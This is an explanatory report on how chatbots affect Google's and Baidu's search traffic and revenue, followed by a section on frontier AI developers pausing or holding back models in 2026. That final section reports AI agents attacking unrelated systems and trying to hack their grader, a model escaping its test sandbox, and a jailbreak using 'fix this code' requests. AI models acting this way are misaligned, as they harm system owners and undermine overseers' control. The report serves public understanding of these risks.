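ChatGPT's share of searches cannot show whether Google has lost any. MarTech's *ChatGPT, AI tools gain traction as Google Search slips* reports a survey of 1,500 Americans in which Google's share of general information searches fell from 73% in February 2025 to 66.9% in August, while ChatGPT's rose from 4.1% to 12.5%. Google's share would also fall if people kept making all their old searches on Google and took new questions to ChatGPT.

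Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost All ChatGPT Users Also Use Google* (2025) reported Similarweb's finding that 95.3% of ChatGPT users also visited Google in August 2025. Only 14.3% of Google users visited ChatGPT. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to learn whether ChatGPT users search less than they used to.

*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) uses clickstream data, a timestamped record of the web addresses that a panel of consenting users visits. Among more than a million American desktop users in 2022 and 2023, the researchers found 2,041 who started using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Bard and used it at least weekly for three weeks. They compared these people with others who had not yet started but later would. UCLA Anderson Review describes the study in detail.

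For about 20 weeks, the new users searched as much as before. Their searches then began to fall and ended up 21.7% below the earlier average. The researchers thought people needed those months to learn which questions a chatbot answered well. Searches containing words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, but the users still typed a website's name into Google to find the site. They also saw about as many search advertisements as before.

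ChatGPT could not yet search the web for most of that period. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Qiaoni Shi, Kai Gu and Kai Zhu of Bocconi University studied what happened once ChatGPT could. They followed 45,386 American households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025 and counted how often each loaded a results page from Google, Bing or Yahoo.

During that time 1,008 of the households began using ChatGPT regularly. They had previously made about 35 searches a week. The table gives the change in weekly searches compared with households that had not yet started:

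| Weeks after starting | All new users | Started before February 5, 2025 | Started on or after February 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | +8.8 | +13.0 | +6.2 |
| 4–19 | −5.7 | −0.5 | −14.8 |
| 20–30 | −13.8 | −13.7 | n/a |

Searches rose briefly, then fell to about 39% below the earlier average, though a fall of anywhere from about 13% to 65% would fit the data.

The date in the table is when OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to people without an account. Households that started using ChatGPT after that date cut their searches sooner than those that started before it. This makes sense if ChatGPT could now answer questions about recent news or current prices, which a model cannot answer from its training data alone. But the gap between the two groups was not steady before they adopted ChatGPT, and Shi, Gu and Zhu treat this comparison as exploratory.

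### Why new users may mislead

People may start using a chatbot when their need for information is changing for other reasons. Someone who begins looking for a job, for example, might start using ChatGPT to polish applications and search Google more to find employers, which would fit the rise in searches in the first month of the study. After finding a job, they would search less because their job search was over, not because of ChatGPT.

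A return to normal would not put searches 39% below the earlier average, though, so self-selection could explain the whole fall only if something else also happened. For example, the new job might leave less time at the home computer. Or households that had not yet started using ChatGPT might have been searching more as their own need for it grew, which would make the new users' searches look low by comparison. The researchers found no sign that the two groups' search trends were diverging beforehand, but that test cannot detect a change in someone's life that happens the same week they start using ChatGPT.

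In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic result for search engines. They also used Comscore panel data, covering 2019 to 2024, and found that searches rose briefly after people took up chatbots. They suggested that chatbots and search engines could complement each other. Zhang and colleagues reported that new chatbot users also visited a wider range of websites.

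This result only partly conflicts with Padilla's, because Shi, Gu and Zhu found that searches rose and later fell in the same households. A chatbot may give people new things to look up in the first few weeks and replace some of their habitual searches only later. The job-hunting explanation would also account for the early rise, so the rise is not good evidence that chatbots make people search more.

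### A date that users did not choose

A better test came when OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to everyone on February 5, 2025. People who already used ChatGPT without an account automatically gained web search. Shi, Gu and Zhu compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT this way with 429 that had used Gemini but never ChatGPT. If both groups had cut their searches by four a week, the estimated effect would be zero, because something other than ChatGPT Search must have affected them both.

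Over the next 25 weeks, the average effect on searches was zero, give or take about 3.7 searches a week. So wider access to ChatGPT Search did not cause a large overall fall in searches, though it could have caused a modest one.

The average combines different results for light and heavy searchers. Households that had made fewer than about 18.5 searches a week cut their weekly searches by 3.7, or 35.8%. Heavier searchers made 2.9 more a week, a change well within the margin of error. If both groups had responded alike, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

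The recorded ChatGPT sessions seem too few to explain such a large fall. Light searchers added only about 0.11 sessions a week, so each session would have had to replace about 34 searches to account for the fall of 3.7 searches a week. The researchers probably missed many sessions, because they identified them from page requests that ChatGPT seldom made for people without an account. Light searchers in the Gemini group may also have begun searching more for unrelated reasons, which would make the ChatGPT group's searches seem to fall. The finding that light searchers responded more is therefore more reliable than the 35.8% estimate.

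The two groups also used search engines for different things. Light searchers more often clicked through to online tools, such as Microsoft's Math Solver, and to consumer brands' websites, while heavy searchers more often went to social media. ChatGPT can solve an equation or compare two phones, but it can't replace social media for someone who wants to watch a particular YouTube video.

After February 5, search engines sent about 46% fewer visits to online tools and 27% fewer to brand websites, with no clear change for social media. These estimates are shaky, and with another statistical method the researchers could not rule out that nothing had changed. If the drop for brand websites is real, it should worry Google more than the loss of "how" and "why" questions that Padilla and colleagues found, because advertisers want to reach people researching a purchase.

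### What websites lose

When a search moves to ChatGPT, a website is also likely to lose a visitor, because only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions lead to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it, compared with 9.6% of households that used Google.

Part of the difference could come from the tasks, since someone who wants help with an essay doesn't need to visit a website. Shi, Gu and Zhu could not see what people typed, so they compared ChatGPT and Google sessions that took place amid similar browsing, based on the sites a household had open within 15 minutes of each session. The gap hardly changed. It was also about 29 percentage points when they compared sessions within the same household.

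Websites that rely on advertising do worst. Their share of ChatGPT's referrals is 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's. Reference sites get a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, but ChatGPT sends far fewer visits, so these sites may still get less traffic overall.

### What a desktop panel misses

All three research groups used Comscore's panels, and Padilla's and Shi's studies covered only desktop computers. But Graphite, a marketing agency, found that mobile apps accounted for 75% of monthly AI sessions in the United States.

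The lack of phone data could distort the results in either direction. Someone who has used ChatGPT on a phone for a year may be counted as a non-user, and including such people in the comparison group would hide part of the fall in searches. Someone who switches from searching on a laptop to searching on a phone will seem to have stopped searching.

The latest of these data end in July 2025, when ChatGPT had far fewer users than it does now and Google had just opened AI Mode to all Americans. People who started using ChatGPT in 2026 may be less eager than the early users, but they started with a much better product.

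### Why Google's queries are still growing

On October 28, 2026, Pichai said that Google's query growth over the past year was "the highest it's been in the last five years", Ehsan reported. The analytics company Datos estimated that Google searches rose 21.64% in 2024, according to *Google Search is 373x bigger than ChatGPT search*.

This is consistent with the studies, which estimate how much people search compared with how much they would have searched without a chatbot. Google reports the total, which can rise even while chatbots slow its growth. Suppose that the 14.3% of Google users who visited ChatGPT in August 2025 had all cut their searches by 39%, Shi, Gu and Zhu's estimate for new users after 20 to 30 weeks. If they had previously searched as much as everyone else, Google would have lost 5.6% of its queries, and the other users would have had to search only 6.5% more to make up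 for it. The share of Google users who also use ChatGPT has probably grown since then, so the loss to make up may now be larger.

New users may have filled some of the gap, but probably not on American desktops. In Shi, Gu and Zhu's data, the share of households that searched on Google stayed near 49% throughout. Any large gain in users must have come from phones or from other countries, which neither desktop study covered.

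People also seem to be asking more questions in total. Tom's Guide noted that ChatGPT went from about 1 billion prompts a day to 2.5 billion in roughly seven months. If all of the extra 1.5 billion had replaced Google searches, Google would have lost about 11% of its volume in that time. Graphite found no downward trend in visits to Google and concluded that the market as a whole was growing. It also noted that 48% of prompts had nothing to do with search. Many of the others may be questions that people would once have asked a friend or never asked.

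Google has also been regaining some of the questions that suit a chatbot. According to Datos figures in UCLA Anderson Review, queries of six to nine words have grown fastest, which suggests that people now phrase searches much like chatbot prompts. Google's new search box encourages this. In EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI*, the analyst Nate Elliott argued that Google would win by "convincing people that they don't need to go to a different place" for AI answers.

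Longer queries do not by themselves raise the total number of searches, since one long question can replace three short ones. Follow-up questions in AI Mode could raise it if Google counts each one as a query. AI Overviews seem a less likely cause, since they did not make people search more in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

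## What generated answers do to search revenue at Google and Baidu

Advertisers pay for clicks, so a search company can handle many more queries without earning much more. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Google's queries grew at their fastest rate in five years, but growth in its search revenue slowed from 17% to 12%. Advertising revenue fell 22% at Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine.

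### Google's revenue since 2022

Google's advertising revenue was growing slowly even before ChatGPT. In the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before its release, revenue rose 2.5% to $54.48 billion, according to figures in RTTNews' *Alphabet Q3 Results Miss Street View As YouTube Ad Revenues Drop*. Four years later it was about 50% higher, at $82.01 billion. Search brought in about $187 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $149 billion in all of 2021. The search figures come from the "Search and other" line in Google's accounts, which also covers advertisements in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store.

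So the collapse that Google's managers feared in December 2022 has not happened, although revenue might have grown even faster without chatbots.

Search growth reached 17% in the last quarter of 2025, as Pichai reported in *Q4 earnings call*, and peaked early in 2026:

| Quarter of 2026 | Search revenue | Growth in search revenue | Growth in cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60.4 billion | 19% | 63% |
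| Second | $63.27 billion | 17% | 82% |
| Third | $63.35 billion | 12% | 103% |

Exchange rates raised Alphabet's reported revenue growth in the first quarter of 2026, because sales in euros or yen are worth more dollars when the dollar weakens. In the *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said that total revenue had grown 22%, but only 19% at constant exchange rates. She attributed the growth in search mainly to retailers and financial companies.

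### What executives said on October 28

When Alphabet presented its third-quarter results, an analyst asked why faster growth in queries was not producing faster growth in revenue. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, gave several reasons, listed in *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026). He said that AI Mode queries were growing strongly and earned less than ordinary searches, but he called exchange rates "the single largest driver" of the slowdown since the second quarter. He also said that the end of a European customs exemption for cheap parcels had hurt Asian retailers, and that media companies' spending had settled down after the football World Cup.

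Some reports left out most of this. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) quotes an article in The Register that gives AI Mode as the only cause.

Ashkenazi added that the comparison was now with a stronger period, because search growth had sped up in late 2025. She said this lowered growth by about three percentage points and expected the effect to continue in the fourth quarter. It does not explain why revenue was flat between the second and third quarters of 2026. Between the same quarters of 2025, revenue rose nearly 5%, from about $54 billion to $56.57 billion. A similar rise in 2026 would have brought third-quarter revenue to about $66 billion and kept annual growth at 17%.

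Alphabet's shares fell about 12.6% the next day, erasing nearly $500 billion in market value (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*). The drop is a poor measure of what investors thought AI Mode would cost Alphabet. Search revenue was $1.5 billion below analysts' forecasts, but earnings per share were also $2.12 instead of the forecast $3.01, partly because Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its investments in other companies. Alphabet also expected to spend significantly more on data centers and equipment in 2027.

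### Fewer extra clicks

Alphabet's quarterly filing to US regulators reports the number of paid clicks separately from their price. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the average price of a click rose 4%. Together, these increases amount to growth of about 12% (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.123), which matches the rise in search revenue.

Over the first nine months of 2026, clicks rose 11% and the price again rose 4%. Clicks rose only 8% in the last three of those months, so they must have risen about 12.5% in the first half of the year. Growth in clicks therefore slowed by four or five points, while growth in prices hardly changed.

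This fits poorly with Schindler's explanation. A stronger dollar lowers the dollar value of a click in Germany or Japan, but it doesn't stop anyone from clicking. If exchange rates did the most damage, the effect should have been visible in prices. The published percentages are rounded, so price growth could have slowed by as much as 1.5 percentage points. A larger currency effect is possible if growth in local-currency prices sped up enough to offset the rest, but neither Schindler's remarks nor the published percentages establish that it did.

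A slowdown in clicks could mean that people are moving to a form of search with fewer advertisements to click, or that Asian retailers are buying fewer advertisements.

### Whether AI Mode takes money from ordinary search

Google does not regularly publish how many queries it receives, so outsiders cannot calculate its revenue per query. Pichai gave no percentage for the record growth in queries, and the result depends heavily on that missing number:

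| If queries grew by | Paid clicks per query | Revenue per query |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Up 3% | Up 7% |
| 12% | Down 4% | Unchanged |
| 20% | Down 10% | Down 7% |

Datos estimated that Google queries grew by more than 20% in 2024. If Google counted queries the same way, a five-year record for growth in 2026 would put it in the bottom row or below. But Google's own count may show much slower growth.

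Even a fall in revenue per query would not prove cannibalisation. Suppose 100 ordinary searches earn $1 each, and people ask 20 extra questions in AI Mode that earn 20 cents each. Revenue per query drops from $1 to about 87 cents, but total revenue rises from $100 to $104. If the 20 questions had replaced 20 ordinary searches, total revenue would have dropped to $84.

TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) reports that Schindler said most AI Mode queries were "incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them. Suppose 51 of every 100 were incremental and the other 49 replaced searches of average value. AI Mode would then add to Google's revenue if each of its queries earned more than 49% as much as an ordinary search. But if the lost searches were mostly for things like mattresses and hotels, and earned twice the average, each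 AI Mode query would have to earn more than 98% as much. Google has not said how much less AI Mode earns, or which searches it replaces.

Schindler's explanation suggests that AI Mode replaces some searches. Queries that people would not otherwise have made can't reduce revenue, even if they earn very little. If AI Mode slowed the growth of search revenue, some of its queries probably replaced searches that would have earned more. His answer is therefore close to an admission of cannibalisation, unless he meant only that the extra queries brought in little money, which was roughly what the analyst had asked about.

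AI Overviews may have a different effect. They did not measurably change clicks on advertisements in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, and in April Pichai credited them with driving growth in search.

Google is trying to earn more from AI Mode. In the spring it was testing an ad format called Direct Offers with companies such as Gap and L'Oréal, and another that showed which retailers sold a product AI Mode had recommended. In October it expanded ads in AI Mode beyond the United States. It also announced "multi-turn" ads, which can appear as a conversation continues, for American users.

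Schindler argued that many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", an advertising term for the research people do before they are ready to buy. Someone might first ask why their knees hurt after running, then whether their shoes could be the cause, and then which pair to buy. Advertisers will pay little for the first question, but Google might earn something from the third if the person is still in the same conversation. This is still a forecast, but it is plausible, and Google has more experience than anyone in selling such advertisements.

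Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, considers all but one of Google's reasons for the slowdown temporary. The exception is most likely AI Mode's lower income. Exchange rates may reverse and the World Cup will drop out of the comparison, but if people keep moving to AI Mode, its effect on revenue will grow until its advertisements earn as much as those in regular search.

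### The bill for computing

Pichai said in April that Google had cut the cost of its core AI responses in search by more than 30% since upgrading AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3. Even with a 30% saving on each response, the total cost would rise if Google generated more than about 43% more of them.

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, more than double the $24 billion of a year earlier. About two-thirds went on servers and networking equipment and the rest on data centers. Free cash flow, the money left from a company's operations after such spending, fell from $10.1 billion in the first quarter to minus $9.1 billion in the third, and was already negative in the second. Most of the drop came from higher spending, since operations still brought in about $42 billion in the third quarter, compared with $45.8 billion in the first.

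Alphabet expected to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026. Rijo reports that the company had signed contracts to buy another $924.4 billion of goods and services in the coming years, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights.

Not all of this spending goes to defending search, because Google also rents out much of its computing power and sells access to its models through its cloud business. Cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter, according to Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and 103% in the third, to $30.71 billion. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported that the cloud business's operating profit rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion in a year. That $7.5 billion increase in profit is larger than the increase in search revenue over the same period, which was $6.8 billion before costs.

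Google's cloud profit doesn't yet reflect the full cost of its newest equipment. Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they use it, so this year's purchases will reduce profits for several years. Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of its equipment serves search, the Gemini app or cloud customers. If demand for cloud services stays strong, cloud income from the same data centers can pay for AI search while AI Mode earns too little. If demand weakens, search revenue will have to cover far more equipment than search needs.

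### Baidu's falling advertising

Baidu responded to ChatGPT faster than most companies. It presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, about five weeks after Google announced Bard, and opened it to the public at the end of August, after Chinese regulators approved it. Baidu then rebuilt its search engine around generated answers. By the summer of 2025, more than half of its mobile results pages contained AI-generated material. That July, it replaced its search box with one that accepted long questions and images, almost a year before Google made a similar change.

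Baidu's advertising revenue fell 6% from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2025, 15% in the second and 18% in the third. In the third quarter of 2026 it fell another 22%, from 15.3 billion yuan to 11.9 billion (about $1.8 billion), the Chinese business newspaper 中国商报 reported in *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026).

Baidu had hoped that new kinds of advertising would make up for falling revenue from conventional advertising. It sells advertisers AI agents and "digital humans", or computer-generated presenters. Revenue from these services grew 262% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, but a year later it had fallen 15%, to 2.4 billion yuan. Conventional advertising revenue fell more over the same period, by about 24%, but the newer services no longer offset any of that loss.

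Baidu blamed the weak economy, tight advertising budgets and growing competition. It also said it was putting users' experience ahead of short-term income while it rebuilt search. In *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026), the news site 凤凰网 interpreted this as an admission that Baidu's own answers were displacing its advertisements.

### Rivals, answers and the economy

Changes in the number of people using Baidu's app can be used to separate these causes roughly. The app had 708 million monthly users in September 2025 and 604 million a year later, a fall of about 15%. If advertising revenue per user had stayed the same, total advertising revenue would have dropped to about 13.1 billion yuan, so the loss of users would account for about two-thirds of the actual fall. The other third comes from a 9% drop in revenue per user, which could reflect the weak economy, generated answers, or people who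 kept the app but searched less.

This calculation has weaknesses. The people who left may have been light users who earned Baidu little, in which case their departure explains less of the fall. Baidu also sells advertisements outside the app. But a weak economy, though it gives advertisers a reason to spend less, doesn't explain why 100 million people would stop using a free search app.

Other companies' results also suggest that the economy was not the main problem, as Chinese advertisers were spending more elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2025, Baidu's advertising revenue fell 18%, while advertising revenue at Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, grew by about a fifth.

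Many users probably went to other companies' chatbots. Doubao, from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile cited by 凤凰网. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao came next. Some people also look for advice on Xiaohongshu, a social network, so chatbots may not explain the whole loss. The figures also do not show whether individual people moved from one app to another.

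AI has therefore probably hurt Baidu more by giving people alternatives to its search engine than by obscuring Baidu's ads. Baidu's generated answers may even have kept some users who would otherwise have left.

### Why Google has done better

The most important difference is that Google's audience is still growing. Its queries were at a record high while Baidu's app was losing a seventh of its users. A search company that keeps its users can experiment with advertisements in a new format and wait for the income. Baidu launched an AI product early and still lost users, unlike the invented company in the opening example, which kept every customer by launching one.

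Google also faced competitors that were smaller relative to its own business. Doubao has more than two-thirds as many monthly users as Baidu's app, and several other Chinese chatbots come from companies that already had huge audiences. ChatGPT is much larger than Doubao, but AI Overviews alone reach more than twice as many people in a month as ChatGPT does in a week. Google's payments to Apple and its control of Android and Chrome help it reach those people, while Baidu has no comparable control over Chinese phones.

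Google and Baidu also made different choices about advertisements. Google kept the ordinary results page for most searches and put its fullest generated answers in a separate mode, so most people looking for a mattress still saw paid links. Baidu changed its main product more quickly and accepted lower income during the change. It may not have had a better option, because chatbots were already drawing users away.

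Like Google, Baidu now sells computing power to other companies. Its cloud infrastructure revenue rose 94% in a year, from 4.2 billion yuan to 8.2 billion, more than offsetting a 3.4 billion yuan drop in advertising revenue. But this has not restored its profits. Excluding its video service, Baidu had an adjusted operating profit of 1.69 billion yuan on sales of about 25 billion, a margin of 7%, according to 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). Google's cloud business had a margin of 36%. The day after Baidu reported these results, its shares fell to a record low that valued the company at about $24 billion, although it held $41 billion in cash and investments.

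## Models held back and models hurried in 2026

While Google and Baidu worked on making money from generated answers, frontier models became good enough at hacking to worry their developers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model for safety reasons. Anthropic also dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and cited other developers' behavior in its explanation.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

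Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities. If Anthropic's models outgrew its ability to protect them, the policy required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The commitment covered both development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. It applied regardless of what Anthropic's rivals were doing.

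Anthropic replaced this promise on February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards that the company plans to adopt in any case from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list alone. It now promises to delay a model in only two situations, and both depend on competitors:

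| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it does |
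| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one has weak safeguards | Nothing about delay |

The last row is not in the policy but follows from the others. It covers the case where a pause would hurt Anthropic the most. The promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

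Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It says that if a careful company stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

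Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also been slow to act. And one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards the policy envisaged for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible".

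This is better evidence of race dynamics than anything from the GPT-4o or o3 launches, because Anthropic itself named its competitors as a reason for weakening a commitment. But it concerns a written policy rather than a launch. Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen and that it had met its existing safety levels at reasonable cost, so there is no sign that it would have had to pause that month without the change.

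Whether the new promise is worse depends partly on how rivals respond. An unconditional promise to stop gives a competitor a chance to overtake, while a promise to be as careful as everyone else gives competitors a reason to improve, since their caution would slow Anthropic down. OpenAI's 2025 adjustment clause also made safeguards depend on rivals, though OpenAI said it would announce any reduction. The word "all" weakens Anthropic's version because the promise requires strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model, so a single careless or secretive one releases Anthropic from it.

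Anthropic added some duties in exchange. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers, and in some circumstances outside experts must review the report. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets, not "hard commitments". Outsiders can easily check whether a report has appeared, but they will find it much harder to tell whether Anthropic should have delayed a model. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, and the July 8 version still contained the appendix on competitors.

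### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, in the same month that it changed the policy. Companies can use that skill to repair their programs, but criminals can also use it to break into them, so it matters who gets the model first. Until June, Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. It then released models of this class to the public with stronger safeguards, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The public model was called Claude Fable 5.

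This was a long staged release. Microsoft, by comparison, had kept most people on the Bing Chat waiting list for only weeks. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

On a Friday in June, soon after the public release, the White House imposed export controls that shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government acted on a jailbreak that Amazon had reported to it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #173*, which strongly criticized the decision. Fable refused requests to hack a server, but it would find security flaws if someone gave it a program and asked it to "fix this code". An attacker could then work out how to exploit those flaws.

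Mowshowitz objected that two models already on sale, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had easily found the same flaws. Anthropic also couldn't remove the problem without making Fable worse at programming, because a model has to recognize a security flaw to repair it. Mowshowitz wrote on the seventh day of the shutdown, which was not permanent. By November the public could use a successor, Fable 5.2.

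This pause applied to only one company while others kept selling models that could do some of the same things, so it did much less for security than a rule covering all of them would have. Neither a rival's launch nor Anthropic's own policy caused the pause.

### OpenAI stops training for two weeks

In early August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, and it slowed the model's development, Constantin (2026) reported on August 7 in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model rated "high", but during development for one rated "critical". That is why the company interrupted its work instead of only delaying the launch.

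Later reports described a wider pause. On August 18, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test it, and that OpenAI had stopped training frontier models and moved resources to safety. A day later, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) gave the pause's length as two weeks. The earliest report came out about two weeks before these two, so all three probably describe a single pause in the first half of August.

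Stopping the training of frontier models for two weeks is a more serious step than moving a launch date by that long, because it delays whatever the company would have built next. The Verge's account of GPT-5.2 suggests that competition had moved that model's release by about two weeks. After the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer. If this continued, developers might lose the ability to understand what they were making.

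The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Without being asked, a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same tendencies could take over computers across the internet. He wrote that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as though this one had been its own.

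He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this whatever others did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

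When activists first proposed a slowdown in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. The models of that time could not act on their own or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, he thought that researchers had plenty to study and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Heads of other large AI companies, including Altman and Elon Musk, joined the call within two days, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between competing laboratories but noted that other forces were still pushing them to go faster.

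By September 29, OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected the launch to be delayed. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra was available by mid-November, about seven weeks later.

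The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If the report is right, OpenAI became cautious only after an accident. The executives may have been worried about falling behind, but Basu's summary gives no reason for their decision, so it isn't evidence that a rival hurried them.

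### Limits on capability

Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed it was safe to release their companies' best models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff also debated keeping future models for internal use. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports that view, because an agent that can break out of a test environment can cause harm even if it is never released.

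On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity has some advantages for a treaty between companies because it is a single number, it tends to fall as models get larger and train on more data, and companies can use it without agreeing on which skills are dangerous.

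Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on December 4. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model far better at finding software flaws without making it any better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a model that is much more dangerous when used for hacking.

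Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so they would have to convert their figures to a common unit, such as perplexity per character. They would need a test text that none of them had used in training, because a model is much better at predicting text it was trained on. These problems look solvable, but it is harder to find a measure that rises with dangerous skills, whatever training method produced them, and that a company cannot easily keep low.

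### Restraint or salesmanship

Anthropic and OpenAI say they held models back for safety. Sceptics suspect that such announcements are advertising, since calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful. Others suspect that companies warn of danger to get regulation that hurts their competitors. Amodei acknowledged in September that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

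Advertising alone does not easily explain why Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. A company could get the same publicity by announcing a model and releasing it a few weeks later, without giving up months of sales while competitors catch up. In the terms Helen Toner and her colleagues used for Claude's first delay, the wait was an installment cost. Only Anthropic knows how large it was, because Amodei gave no figure for the lost revenue and outsiders cannot tell how many customers Anthropic had the computing power to serve that spring.

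Publicity may still have partly offset the harm from the delay. Basu noted that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to disclose serious risks in a prospectus, so although the warning looks like selling fear, it would probably be there even if it frightened buyers away. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.1 was even less useful as advertising, because OpenAI was telling customers that a product had failed an internal standard.

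The argument that regulation would give Anthropic an advantage rests on the rules it has asked for. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes treating frontier models somewhat like airliners. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would need outside testing for cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. A large company can pay for such tests more easily than a start-up, and one that already has outside evaluators in its offices would have less to change than its competitors.

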